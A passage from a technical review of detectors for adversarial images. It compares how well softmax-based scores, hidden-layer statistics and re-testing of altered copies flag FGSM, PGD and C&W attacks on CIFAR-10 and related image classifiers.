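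Pang and colleagues then trained a network to give the wrong classes nearly equal probabilities on clean images. The AUROC of tail entropy against FGSM on CIFAR-10 rose to 0.914, probably because an uneven tail is easier to detect when nearly all clean tails are even. Ordinary training leaves clean tails more varied. The AUROC of confidence also rose, to 0.926, and remained slightly higher than that of tail entropy.

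### Why total variation is a poor measure of irregularity

Local irregularity is meant to measure steps in the profile. An attack might create a step by raising two or three incorrect classes well above the others, or by dropping the correct class to an unusual place lower in the ranking. Tail entropy doesn't show where in the ranking such unevenness lies.

A natural first idea is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring entries. In a sorted list, every entry is at most as large as the one before, so the intermediate terms cancel:

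(q₁ − q₂) + (q₂ − q₃) + … + (q_{K−1} − q_K) = q₁ − q_K

Total variation equals the profile's first entry minus its last, whether the profile falls smoothly or in abrupt steps. With 1,000 classes, the last entry can't exceed 0.001, so total variation is practically the same as the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

Computing it in the original class order prevents this cancellation, but then the result depends on how the classes are numbered. In the order A, B, C, D, E, the example's total variation is 0.97 for the clean image and 1.84 for the attacked one. Swapping A and B changes these values to 1.93 and 0.99, so the clean image now appears more irregular. This happens because a large probability at the end of the list has one neighbour instead of two.

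Total variation also refers to a distance between two probability distributions, half the sum of the absolute differences between matching classes. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2019) uses it in a detector that averages the softmax outputs for each class and rejects an image whose output is unusually far from the average for its predicted class. This distance doesn't depend on the class order, because it compares each class only with itself. It can in principle flag predictions that are too confident as well as too uncertain. But if the average output gives the predicted class 0.97, even an output of 1.00 is only 0.03 away, so there is little room to detect overconfidence.

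### Second differences of the log-profile

Second differences of the sorted log-probabilities avoid both problems. Let dᵣ = ln qᵣ − ln qᵣ₊₁ be the drop from rank r to the next. The second difference at rank r is dᵣ − dᵣ₊₁, and local irregularity is the sum of the absolute values of these second differences. Sorting removes the dependence on class numbers. Taking second differences keeps the sum from depending only on the end points, so a profile that falls in uneven steps has a larger sum than one that falls steadily between the same end points.

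Each drop dᵣ is simply the difference between two neighbouring logits, so the second differences equal those of the sorted logits, which makes the example easy to work out by hand:

| Profile | Sorted logits | Drops | Second differences | Absolute sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6, 2, 1, 0, −1 | 4, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 0, 0 | 3 |
| Boundary | 3.5, 3.5, 1.5, 0, −1.5 | 0, 2, 1.5, 1.5 | −2, 0.5, 0 | 2.5 |
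| Attacked | 5, 2, 1, 0, −2 | 3, 1, 1, 2 | 2, 0, −1 | 3 |

The clean profile and the successful attack have the same score. Multiplying all logits by a constant also multiplies the score by that constant. Dividing the score by the total drop from first to last place removes this dependence on scale, but the two profiles still tie, with scores of 0.43, 0.50 and 0.43.

Irregularity also overlaps with the logit margin, which is the first drop in the profile. If each drop is no larger than the one before, the second differences are all zero or positive, and the sum reduces to the first drop minus the last. For a profile that levels off smoothly, irregularity therefore mostly measures the margin, and a good AUROC could come entirely from the margin.

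Leaving out the top class reduces the overlap. Computed from rank 2 onward, the example's scores are 0 for the clean image, 0.5 at the boundary and 1 after the attack. The clean score is zero only because the example's lower logits are evenly spaced, and real logits are not.

### How irregular are clean profiles?

A log-profile is curved even without an attack. *Efficient One Pass Self-distillation with Zipf's Label Smoothing* (2022) reports that the softmax outputs of fully trained networks follow Zipf's law across different datasets and models, with the value at rank r proportional to r^(−α). (This α is a decay rate, unrelated to the one in the Rényi formula.) The log-profile then drops by α ln((r + 1)/r) from rank r to rank r + 1, and this drop shrinks as r increases. The second differences add up to α ln(2(K − 1)/K), or about 0.59α with ten classes and 0.69α with 1,000. A perfectly smooth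 Zipf profile therefore has a positive irregularity score that depends only on α and K. A useful measure would have to subtract the normal curve and score the remainder.

The profiles of individual images also scatter around any average curve. Suppose the logits are independent draws, as in the model that Cubuk and colleagues used, and follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. By a standard result, the drop after rank r then has a mean and standard deviation of 1/r. For ten classes, a profile with exactly the average drops would have an irregularity of 0.89, but random profiles average 2.39 because chance makes some drops larger than average and others smaller. Real logits are neither independent nor exactly exponential, but the calculation suggests that a step left by FGSM would have to stand out from considerable natural irregularity.

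Irregularity in the pixels does reveal FGSM. Corbino computed a score from the differences between neighbouring pixels in the picture of peppers, and FGSM at ε = 16/255 raised it to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its clean value. PGD raised it to only 1.9 to 2.2 times, although it fooled the classifier more thoroughly. The score detects FGSM because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, and FGSM adds fine-grained noise across the whole image. Neighbouring ranks in a softmax profile have no such connection, so the result is little evidence about the profile.

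Among published statistics based on sorted logits, LogitGap is one of the closest to local irregularity. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) introduces it to recognize images unlike the training data, whose logits tend to be flatter. It averages the gaps between the largest logit and each of the others, which gives 5.5, 2.6 and 4.75 for the three example profiles. This measures how far the top class is above the rest, but not how evenly the rest decrease.

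Nobody appears to have published a test of second differences against FGSM, so it is unknown how well local irregularity works as a detection score. The results for tail entropy are the closest available evidence.

### An experiment that would settle it

A fair test would use several separately trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For every correctly classified test image, the experimenter would record the log-probabilities of the clean version and of FGSM and PGD versions at ε = 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. A copy with random noise of the same size would show whether any disturbance, adversarial or not, makes the profile rougher. The experimenter should compute the log-probabilities directly from the logits in double precision, because a very small softmax output can round to zero, where the logarithm is undefined.

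The mean and standard deviation of the second difference at each rank would come from half of the clean images. The score for a new image would be the sum of the squared z-scores of its second differences, computed with those means and standard deviations. On ImageNet, the sum would stop at about rank 10 so that hundreds of tiny probabilities don't dominate it. A second version would start at rank 2 to leave out the margin.

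The baselines are entropy, the probability margin and the logit margin, which is included because of its overlap with irregularity. Irregularity could have a high AUROC on its own just by repeating the margin, so the test should compare two simple trained detectors, such as logistic regressions, one using only the baselines and the other using the baselines plus irregularity. Both should be tested on networks and values of ε not used in training, with separate results for all perturbed images and for successful attacks. If adding irregularity doesn't raise the AUROC by more than the variation between networks, the baselines already capture what it measures.

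## How well have detectors built on softmax scores worked?

Detectors that use only the class scores work very well against attacks that stop just past the decision boundary. Their best-known results, with detection rates near 95% or above, come from these attacks. They work only moderately well against FGSM, where they have reached an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.9. Several detectors that use pixels or hidden layers have come close to 1 on FGSM.

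### Attacks that stop at 50% confidence

Hendrycks and Gimpel noted that if an iterative attack stops once the wrong class has a probability of about 50%, the resulting image is easy to spot, because classifiers usually give clean images a much higher MSP. The KL divergence of the softmax output from uniform is also lower for these attacked images. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave no AUROC for this softmax detector, but they tested whether an attacker could get around it.

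In one test, researchers attacked correctly classified CIFAR-10 images in steps of 1/255, with a penalty on large changes. The attack had 1,000 steps to succeed while keeping the KL divergence within a set distance of the clean average. Without the KL constraint, it succeeded on every image, with a mean L2 distortion (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) of 0.43. When the KL divergence had to stay within one standard deviation of the clean average, success fell to 83% and mean distortion rose to 1.38. Success was 63% with a distortion of 1.08 at half a standard deviation, and 70% with a distortion of 2.82 at a quarter.

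Any image that meets the quarter limit also meets the half limit, so the rise in success from 63% to 70% under the tighter limit must come from the search itself. The success rates therefore reflect this particular attack more than how many such images exist. In two of its three settings, the constrained attack needed an L2 distance below 1.74, the most that an ordinary FGSM step at 8/255 can change a CIFAR-10 image. However, it concentrated its changes more, with a largest pixel change of 0.10 to 0.15 on average. Hendrycks and Gimpel themselves concluded that attackers could already bypass the softmax detector, with some loss of image quality.

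Their best detector did not use the softmax output. It used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in pixel space along which training images vary and ranks them by how much the images vary along each. Photographs vary very little along the low-ranked directions. The detector measured how far an image extended along each direction, divided that by the typical extent in the training data, and computed the variance of the low-ranked values. For CIFAR-10, these were the values from the 2,500th onward, out of 3,072. Part of FGSM's fine-grained noise falls along these low-ranked directions, and dividing by their small typical extent magnifies it.

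This detector had an AUROC of 1.000 against FGSM with a step of 10/255 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Every FGSM image had a variance more than ten standard deviations from the clean average. AUROCs were lower for iterative attacks, at 0.928 on CIFAR-10 and 0.924 on Tiny-ImageNet. When Hendrycks and Gimpel required the iterative attack to keep the variance normal, the attack failed on 92% of the CIFAR-10 images they tried and on all the MNIST ones. FGSM is thus very easy to detect from the pixels, so the subtlety of the attack can't explain a modest result from the softmax output.

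### The gap between the top two scores

In *Classification Score Approach for Detecting Adversarial Example in Deep Neural Network*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2020) subtracted the second-largest class score from the largest and flagged an image if the gap was below a threshold. On MNIST, they reported detection rates of 99.05% for untargeted attacks and 99.9% for targeted attacks. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 94.7% and 95.8%, respectively. The detector needs no second network and no change to the classifier.

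The paper discusses the softmax layer, but the scores it reports are often greater than 1, so they must be logits. The detector therefore uses the logit margin. In one example, a clean handwritten 8 scored 14.1 for "8". After the attack, the scores were 8.417 for "7" and 8.411 for "8", which makes "7" only 0.6% more probable than "8". The average margin on MNIST was 10.641 for clean images and 0.0119 for untargeted attacks. On CIFAR-10 the averages were closer together, at 1.623 and 0.131, which fits the lower detection rates on that dataset.

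These tiny gaps come from the attack that Kwon and colleagues chose. They generated 1,000 targeted and 1,000 untargeted examples per dataset with the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. In its untargeted form, it minimizes

‖δ‖² + c · max(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ, −κ)

Here δ is the perturbation, y is the correct class, c sets the balance between the two terms, and κ is the lead the attacker wants for the wrong class. With κ = 0, the second term stops falling as soon as a wrong class ties with the correct one. Any further change only increases the first term, so the search settles near that tie.

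FGSM has no such stopping point. In the earlier five-class example, where the label flips at ε = 0.125, a detector with a threshold of 0.25 would flag the image only for ε between about 0.117 and 0.133. At ε = 0.25, the image is misclassified with a logit margin of 3, so the detector would accept it.

Kwon and colleagues described FGSM in their background section but did not test their detector on it. They also chose their thresholds by comparing error rates on the images used for the reported results, which tends to make a detector look better than it is. Their C&W result has still held up reasonably well. In *Learning to Detect Adversarial Examples Based on Class Scores*, Uelwer, Michels and De Candido (2021) tested the same gap on three other CIFAR-10 networks, setting the threshold automatically from training data. This method correctly classified 89.9% to 93.7% of clean and C&W images,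 but only 70.4% to 72.6% of clean and FGSM images.

Other studies found the same pattern using the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the score. Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, compared FGSM with DeepFool, which also pushes images toward the nearest decision boundary. Their DeepFool images had an average MSP of only 54.0%.

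| Study and score | Dataset | Attack that stops near the boundary | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, MSP | MNIST | C&W: AUROC 0.986 | AUROC 0.797 |
| Pang and colleagues, MSP | CIFAR-10 | C&W: AUROC 0.995 | AUROC 0.715 |
| Aigrain and Detyniecki, MSP | MNIST | DeepFool: AUROC 0.981 | AUROC 0.856 |
| Aigrain and Detyniecki, MSP | CIFAR-10 | DeepFool: AUROC 0.950 | AUROC 0.895 |
| Uelwer and colleagues, top-two gap, ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | C&W: accuracy 93.5% | accuracy 70.4% |

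Even the detector with the best FGSM figure in the table would be hard to use in practice. Aigrain and Detyniecki tested this MSP detector on CIFAR-10, where it had an AUROC of 0.895. With the threshold set to accept 95% of clean images, it also accepted 71.5% of the FGSM images. On MNIST, it accepted 68.1%.

Kwon and colleagues also tried adding random noise to each MNIST image and checking whether the label changed. Noise often pushes an image next to the boundary back across it, and this check alone caught about 65% of the attacks. Combined with the gap, it caught 99.5% of untargeted and 99.9% of targeted attacks, little more than the gap alone. Both checks depend on the attacked image being close to the boundary.

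Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the threshold can evade it by requiring a larger lead for the wrong class, though the image then needs more distortion. When Pang and colleagues raised κ, the C&W parameter that controls this lead, to 10, the AUROC for detecting C&W images on CIFAR-10 by their low confidence fell from 0.995 to 0.000. Kalita and Singh found that PGD defeats the same rule even when the attack isn't designed to evade the detector.

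### Using every class score

Uelwer and colleagues argued that using the gap discards useful information in the other scores. They trained a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classification method, to separate clean from attacked images using all ten CIFAR-10 scores. The SVM used a radial basis function kernel, so it classified a new image by how close its scores were to those of the training images. Half of the training images were clean and half attacked.

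They chose the FGSM step separately for each network so that about half of the attacks would succeed. The two detection columns show the share of clean and attacked images that each detector labelled correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

| Network | Classifier accuracy, clean | Classifier accuracy after FGSM | Mean L2 distortion | Detection by top-two gap | Detection by SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
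| VGG19 | 93.95% | 39.97% | 17.62 | 71.60% | 82.08% |
| GoogLeNet | 92.85% | 39.85% | 0.26 | 72.60% | 76.05% |
| ResNet18 | 93.07% | 40.18% | 2.72 | 70.40% | 72.58% |

The SVM did better on all three networks, by about 10 points on VGG19 and 2 to 3 on the others. The accompanying F1 scores, which combine precision with the detection rate, allow a rough estimate of its errors. On VGG19, the SVM caught about 82% of the attacks and flagged 18% of the clean images. On ResNet18, it either caught 68% of the attacks and flagged 23% of the clean images, or caught 77% and flagged 32%, depending on which class the F1 score treats as positive.

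The SVM's best FGSM result, on VGG19, needs particular caution because it comes from images with very large changes and may not carry over to FGSM at 8/255. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 17.62 requires an ε of at least 0.32, or 81 gray levels. The corresponding minimum is about 12 levels for ResNet18 and one for GoogLeNet. C&W reduced VGG19's accuracy to 4.75% with a mean distortion of only 0.25, so the network was not especially hard to fool. The gradient at the clean image was probably a poor guide for FGSM, as happens with gradient masking.

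On every network, FGSM was harder for both detectors to detect than C&W, the basic iterative method or the boundary attack, which uses only predicted labels. One likely reason is that the FGSM set contains a perturbed version of every image, including the roughly 40% that the network still classified correctly. Some of those images never reached the decision boundary, so their scores may look normal. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Pang and colleagues counted only successful attacks and confidence still detected them poorly.

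The paper doesn't mention sorting the scores, so the SVM apparently received them in class order. It also calls the class scores "unnormalized", which suggests logits. Both details matter for studying sorted softmax profiles. A cat image misclassified as a dog after FGSM and a truck image misclassified as a ship can have the same sorted profile, but their scores are far apart in class order. With unsorted scores, the SVM would have to learn each combination from its own examples, and ten classes allow 90 ordered pairs for the top two places. But it could also learn that some pairs are common in attacks and rare in clean images, which sorting would hide. Uelwer and colleagues didn't compare sorted and unsorted scores, so their experiment doesn't show how well the sorted profile works.

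The extra scores helped most when the detector had to handle two attacks at once. On a mixture of C&W and the basic iterative method, the gap detector was 67% to 71% accurate, while the SVM was 84% to 90% accurate. A single cutoff can flag small gaps or large ones, but not both. The SVM's advantage was only 0.7 to 2.9 points on a mixture of C&W and FGSM.

### Signals beyond one softmax output

A detector can also run the classifier on altered copies of the image. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) slides a small mask across a CIFAR-10 image, computes the softmax entropy at each position, and averages the results. The idea is that a confident prediction on an attacked image may become uncertain when part of the image is covered. FGSM images generally had higher average entropy than clean ones, but some clean images were uncertain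 even before masking, and some attacked images kept their wrong label under the mask.

The method's default threshold is 0.1 bits, or about 0.07 nats. An image stays below it only if its MSP is about 0.99 under almost every mask. This threshold may suit a very confident ten-class network, but a less confident network would need a higher one.

Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, instead add a little random noise to the image and record how much the outputs of individual neurons inside the network change. These outputs tend to change more for attacked images, but the overall size of the change overlaps with that for clean images, so they train a small classifier on the changes neuron by neuron. With a GoogLeNet on CIFAR-10, the classifier detected FGSM with an AUROC of 0.997 after training on FGSM examples. Its AUROC for FGSM was 0.995 after training on PGD examples and 0.964 after training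 on an attack that alters only a few pixels.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a detector that alters the network's weights rather than the image. It takes 2,000 small random steps around the trained weights and records each image's loss against the label the original network predicted. If the network handles two images in similar ways, their losses should rise and fall together. The detector converts these correlations into distances and scores an image by how far it lies from its ten nearest trusted images.

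On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, this detector's AUROC was 0.880 for FGSM and 0.982 for PGD. Its FGSM result is no better than some results for the MSP, so its main benefit may be that it works on attacks that softmax scores miss. It is slow, taking about 0.12 seconds per image on a high-end GPU, and this version needs all the test images at once.

### Why the figures don't form a ranking

The table collects the CIFAR-10 results for FGSM. It would be a mistake to read it as a league table.

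| Detector | Signal | Network | FGSM result | Needs attacked images for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, MSP | largest softmax value | ResNet-32 | AUROC 0.715 | no |
| Aigrain and Detyniecki, MSP | largest softmax value | Wide ResNet | AUROC 0.895 | no |
| Uelwer and colleagues, gap | top two class scores | three networks | accuracy 70–73% | yes |
| Uelwer and colleagues, SVM | all class scores | three networks | accuracy 73–82% | yes |
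| Lyons Keenan and colleagues | losses under changed weights | ResNet-18 | AUROC 0.880 | no |
| Pu and colleagues | neuron changes under noise | GoogLeNet | AUROC 0.997 | yes |
| Pang and colleagues, kernel density | last hidden layer | ResNet-32 | AUROC 0.997 | no |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel, PCA | pixels | none needed for the score | AUROC 1.000 | no |

A detector's accuracy is usually lower than its AUROC. If the scores of clean and attacked images followed normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.80 would correspond to a best accuracy of about 72% on a balanced set. By this rough conversion, the AUROC would be about 0.78 to 0.80 for the gap detector and 0.80 to 0.90 for the SVM, which would put both within the range covered by the two MSP studies.

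The attacks differ too. Hendrycks and Gimpel used a step of 10/255, Uelwer and colleagues tuned theirs to each network, and Pu and colleagues kept the default settings of their attack software. Neither Lyons Keenan and colleagues nor Aigrain and Detyniecki state the ε they used for FGSM. Since the softmax profile can flatten and then sharpen as ε grows, a different ε could improve or worsen the results of a confidence-based detector.

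The detectors also used different data. Pu and colleagues trained theirs on examples of the attack it later had to detect. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used only trusted clean images as a reference, but their detector could also compare the test images with one another. If many test images come from the same attack, they may form a group that is easier to separate than a single attacked image. An operator who has to judge each image as it arrives can't rely on having such a group.

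The most useful comparison comes from Pang and colleagues, who tested several scores on the same network and the same successful FGSM attacks. Their kernel density score measures how close an image's activations in the last hidden layer are to those of training images in the predicted class. Its AUROC was 0.997 on CIFAR-10 and 0.988 on MNIST, far higher than those of the MSP and tail entropy. Because only the scores varied, they must account for the differences. The last hidden layer contained nearly all the evidence needed to detect FGSM, but much of it was missing from the MSP and tail entropy.

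That advantage disappeared when the attacker knew about the detector. Pang and colleagues added the density score to the C&W objective and attacked the same normally trained network. Almost all the resulting images had a higher density than the median training image, and on CIFAR-10 people could not tell them from the originals.

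## Why do stronger attacks mislead the same scores?

Low confidence indicates an attack only when the attacked image is near a decision boundary. One FGSM step often leaves it there, but the repeated steps of PGD can move it well past the boundary, to a point where the model assigns almost all the probability to the wrong class. A detector that flags low confidence then ranks attacked images as less likely to be attacked than clean ones.

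### What the extra steps do

PGD increases the loss −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class, and this loss can keep rising after the image crosses the decision boundary. The loss is 0.69 when the correct class and one rival each have half the probability, 2.3 when the correct class has 10%, and 6.9 when it has 0.1%. An attack with steps left therefore continues to reduce p_y after the image is misclassified.

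PGD's direction also becomes more focused on one wrong class as the attack succeeds. In the gradient of the loss, each wrong class has a weight equal to its probability. Suppose three wrong classes have probabilities of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02 on the clean image. The first has 43% of their total weight, and FGSM uses these weights for its single step. PGD computes new weights at every step. Once the first class reaches 0.90, with 0.02 for each of the other two, it has 96% of the weight, and the remaining steps mostly widen the gap between it and the correct class.

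In a linear two-class model, the signs of the gradient never change, so FGSM and PGD with the same ε end at the same image. The two attacks therefore differ because of the curvature of deep networks and the competition among wrong classes.

*Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) reports that, on three datasets, networks often misclassified attacked images with high confidence, and stronger attacks produced lower entropy across several attack methods. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) shows that iterative attacks can keep raising the wrong class's logit after its softmax output has reached one, when further steps no longer change the softmax profile.

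### PGD against 14 networks

Kalita and Singh measured the effect on 14 public CIFAR-10 networks from the ResNet, VGG, MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 and RepVGG families. They ran each network with three random seeds, for a total of 42 runs, and attacked 500 test images per run. The seeds changed the images and the random noise, but not the networks' weights. They did not test FGSM. Their PGD attack started from a random point and took ten steps of ε/4, enough to cross the whole allowed range.

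The table gives the AUROC for separating clean from attacked images.

| Score | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Energy | 0.366 | 0.106 | 0.022 |
| Consistency under six mild edits | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Consistency under added noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Embedding drift under the six edits | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

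Energy, a score computed from all the logits, became more misleading as ε grew, as MSP did. At ε = 2/255, reversing the MSP rule would give an AUROC of only 0.630, so neither low nor high confidence was a good sign of attack. This is probably because the small budget left some images near a decision boundary and pushed others far beyond it.

### Re-testing altered copies

The consistency score compares the network's output on an image with its outputs on six mildly altered copies, and a low score is a sign of attack. Kalita and Singh make the copies by rotating the image by 2°, raising its brightness by 10%, raising its contrast by 10%, adding faint noise, blurring it slightly, and compressing it as a JPEG. The score is the average of two numbers: the share of copies that keep the original label, and one minus the mean change in MSP. If four of the six copies keep the label and MSP changes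 by 0.20 on average, the score is (0.67 + 0.80)/2, or about 0.73.

Before running the experiment, Kalita and Singh predicted that this score would detect PGD better than MSP and the margin. It did so in all 42 runs at every ε.

The same score adds little on clean images. Kalita and Singh proved that an edit can change the label only if

γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖₂

Here γ is the logit margin before the edit, and ‖Δ‖₂ is the square root of the summed squared changes in the logits. In tests on clean images, the edits moved the logits of correctly and incorrectly classified images by similar amounts. Labels changed mostly on images with small margins, so the margin already contained most of the information. The consistency score detected ordinary errors by the 14 networks with an AUROC of 0.904, compared with 0.920 for MSP, and it needs seven passes through the network instead of one.

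PGD images are an exception. At the larger budgets, the network is usually more confident on them than on clean images, yet the edits change their labels more often. By the inequality, an edit can change the label of an image with a logit margin of 8 only if it moves the logits by at least 5.7. The edits must therefore move the logits of many attacked images unusually far. Blur and JPEG compression probably remove part of the fine pixel pattern that the attack relies on. Faint random noise leaves most of that pattern in place, which may explain why the noise-only score did almost as badly as MSP at 8/255.

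Re-testing became less effective as ε grew, presumably because images further past the boundary keep their wrong label under more of the edits. The two scores from the last hidden layer were more robust to larger attacks. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's activations are from those of clean training images, allowing for how much the clean activations vary. Its AUROC rose from 0.723 to 0.875 as ε grew. Embedding drift measures how far the activations move under the same six edits, and it had the highest AUROC at every ε. Re-testing therefore loses some useful evidence when it keeps only the label and MSP of each edited copy.

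*AEGIS* makes ten altered copies of each Tiny ImageNet picture, using flips, blur, brightness changes, small masks and JPEG compression. It then measures how much the labels and hidden activations vary across the copies, and how uncertain the predictions are. The detector's AUROC was 0.961 for FGSM and 0.942 for PGD. The complete system also includes a network trained on examples of the same attacks, so these figures don't isolate the benefit of testing altered copies. It is also unclear how the final classifier learned to distinguish clean images from five kinds of attack, since according to the paper it was trained only on clean images.

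### When the attacker plans for re-testing

Kalita and Singh ran their adaptive attack on four of the networks, trying to keep the wrong predictions stable under the six edits. At ε = 8/255, a heavy weight on stability lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.05, but only 9% of predictions changed. This was similar to the result of the 4/255 test described earlier.

A moderate weight on stability reduces the attacker's trade-off between fooling the classifier and evading the detector. At 8/255, it lowered the AUROC to 0.67 while still changing 86% of predictions. At 4/255, the AUROC was also 0.67, and 70% of predictions changed. If the scores of clean and attacked images followed normal curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.67 would catch only about 15% of attacked images at a false positive rate of 5%.

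Kalita and Singh tried one form of adaptive attack, with 20 steps, and do not claim that the detector is robust. A better search might find images that change the prediction and survive the edits more often.

### Flagging high confidence as well

Given the MSP results, an obvious fix is to flag unusually high confidence too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, on networks that classify images as real or AI-generated. Successful white-box attacks, which use the network's gradients, tended to produce low entropy, while successful black-box attacks, which don't, often produced high entropy. They suggest that white-box attacks can drive down the probability of the correct class, while black-box attacks only push the image toward the decision boundary.

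Their method sets two entropy thresholds and flags any image whose entropy falls outside that range. Because the task has only two classes, the method can also correct a flagged prediction by switching to the other label. This wouldn't work with ten classes, where rejecting "dog" leaves nine other labels. With two classes, entropy depends only on the gap between the two logits.

What counts as "unusually confident" depends strongly on the network. Zhang and colleagues set the lower entropy threshold at 10⁻⁶ for UnivFD, which uses features from the image–text model CLIP, and at 10⁻²⁵ for NPR, which detects generation artifacts in neighbouring pixels. If these entropies are in nats, they correspond to logit gaps of about 17 and 62. The upper thresholds were 0.6 for UnivFD and 0.1 for NPR, which correspond to an MSP of about 0.71 and 0.98. NPR's upper threshold would therefore flag a prediction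 with 95% confidence as too uncertain, while UnivFD's would accept it.

But white-box access doesn't guarantee low entropy. Zhang and colleagues ran two white-box attacks designed to keep the entropy near its clean range: PGD with a small ε of 1/255, and a C&W attack that doesn't require the wrong class to lead by any margin. Across four networks and two datasets, the entropy rule alone had an accuracy of 14% to 37%, averaged over the two attacks. The entropy therefore depends more on where the attack stops than on whether it uses gradients.

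Adding a second stage raised these averages to between 58% and 91%. This stage compares the softmax output before and after random changes such as blurring, cropping or flipping, so it is another form of re-testing. The attacks were designed against the entropy thresholds, so the results don't show how well the second stage would work against an attacker who also planned for it.

Long before this work, Hendrycks and Gimpel constrained attacks to keep the softmax output within a band around the average for clean images, with some loss of image quality. A two-sided rule accepts outputs within such a band.

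### How many clean images would a two-sided rule flag?

Many clean images also receive very high confidence scores. In one analysis by Kalita and Singh, about 600 of the 1,000 clean images in each run had an MSP of at least 0.90, and only 15 of those predictions were wrong. Treating every image at or above 0.90 as suspicious would therefore flag about 60% of clean images.

A usable upper threshold has to be much closer to one. Suppose an operator accepts a 5% false positive rate and splits it equally between the lower and upper thresholds. The upper threshold can then flag only the 2.5% of clean images with the highest MSP, so it catches an attacked image only if the network is more confident on that image than on the other 97.5% of clean images.

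The AUROC doesn't determine how often this happens. At 8/255, flagging high MSP instead of low MSP would have an AUROC of 0.977, but the upper threshold could still catch as few as 8% of the attacks. This worst case would occur if a small group of clean images had higher confidence than most of the attacked ones. Under the assumption of equal normal curves, the rule would do much better:

| PGD budget | AUROC when high MSP marks an attack | Rough share caught by the upper threshold |
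|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.630 | 7% |
| 4/255 | 0.895 | 43% |
| 8/255 | 0.977 | 80% |

The last column is an estimate. Under the same assumption, the lower threshold would add few detections, but it could add more if some images attacked at 2/255 lie near a boundary. The two-sided rule therefore looks most promising against large PGD perturbations, because small ones can change predictions without making the network unusually confident. On the four networks in the adaptive-attack test, ordinary PGD at 4/255 already changed nearly every prediction, so an attacker would have little reason to use the larger budget.

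Zhang and colleagues' accuracy results on clean images give a range for the false-alarm rate of their complete two-stage method. The method reverses the label of each image it flags, which makes correct predictions wrong and wrong ones correct. The share of clean images it flagged is therefore at least as large as the drop in accuracy. For UnivFD on the ProGAN dataset, accuracy fell from 98.76% to 98.18%, so the method flagged between 0.6% and 3.1% of clean images. For FreqNet, a network that uses high-frequency patterns, accuracy on the GenImage dataset fell from 95.83% to 85.72%, so the method flagged between 10% and 18%. These figures don't show how many false alarms came from the upper threshold, the lower threshold or the second stage.

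### Probing with masks

The detector in *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* slides a mask across an image and flags the image if the average entropy is high. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 depended strongly on whether the attack was iterative.

| Mask size | FGSM | PGD | Basic iterative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 pixels | 84.0% | 71.0% | 60.5% |
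| 7 × 7 pixels | 85.5% | 76.0% | 62.5% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 83.5% | 74.5% | 60.5% |

These figures are accuracies on clean and attacked images together, so guessing would give 50% on a balanced set. With the 7 × 7 mask, the detector caught 93% of FGSM images but, judging by its precision, also flagged about 22% of clean ones. Images made with PGD and the basic iterative method had entropies closer to those of clean images. The repeated steps in these attacks apparently made the wrong class strong enough to stay dominant when part of the image was missing.

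The detector would probably do worse in use than these results suggest, because the researchers tried several thresholds for each attack and reported the best. They also gave no MSP baseline, so it is unclear how much the masks improve on the entropy of the uncovered image, which already separates some FGSM images from clean ones.

Detection also depended on the classifier. The table's figures come from a ResNet-18 with 96% classification accuracy. With a ResNet-18 at 80.8% accuracy, FGSM detection fell to 65.0%, presumably because a weaker classifier is uncertain about more clean images. A ResNet-50 with a similar classification accuracy, 79.1%, reached 77.5% detection. The paper's explanation is the ResNet-50's greater depth, but VGG-11, a much shallower network with 81.3% classification accuracy, reached 77.0% detection, so depth can't be the whole explanation.

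### Probing with text prompts

A vision-language model such as CLIP can compare an image with any written phrase. It classifies the image by finding the class description that fits best, such as "a photo of a ship". Its responses to phrases outside the class list may contain evidence that the class probabilities lack. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, compared each image with 70 general prompts about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. They summarized the similarities in 43 numbers, including how much the responses changed under small shifts, blur and contrast changes, and trained a small neural network to detect attacks from those numbers.

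They did not test plain FGSM. The closest attack they tested was MI-FGSM, which repeats gradient-sign steps and carries over part of the direction from earlier steps. The table shows the range of AUROCs across three CLIP-style models.

| Dataset | MSP | Response profile, trained on MI-FGSM | Response profile, trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.926–0.939 | 0.979–0.986 | 0.924–0.951 |
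| STL-10 | 0.688–0.785 | 0.954–0.984 | 0.934–0.941 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.936–0.999 | 0.947–1.000 | 0.928–0.995 |

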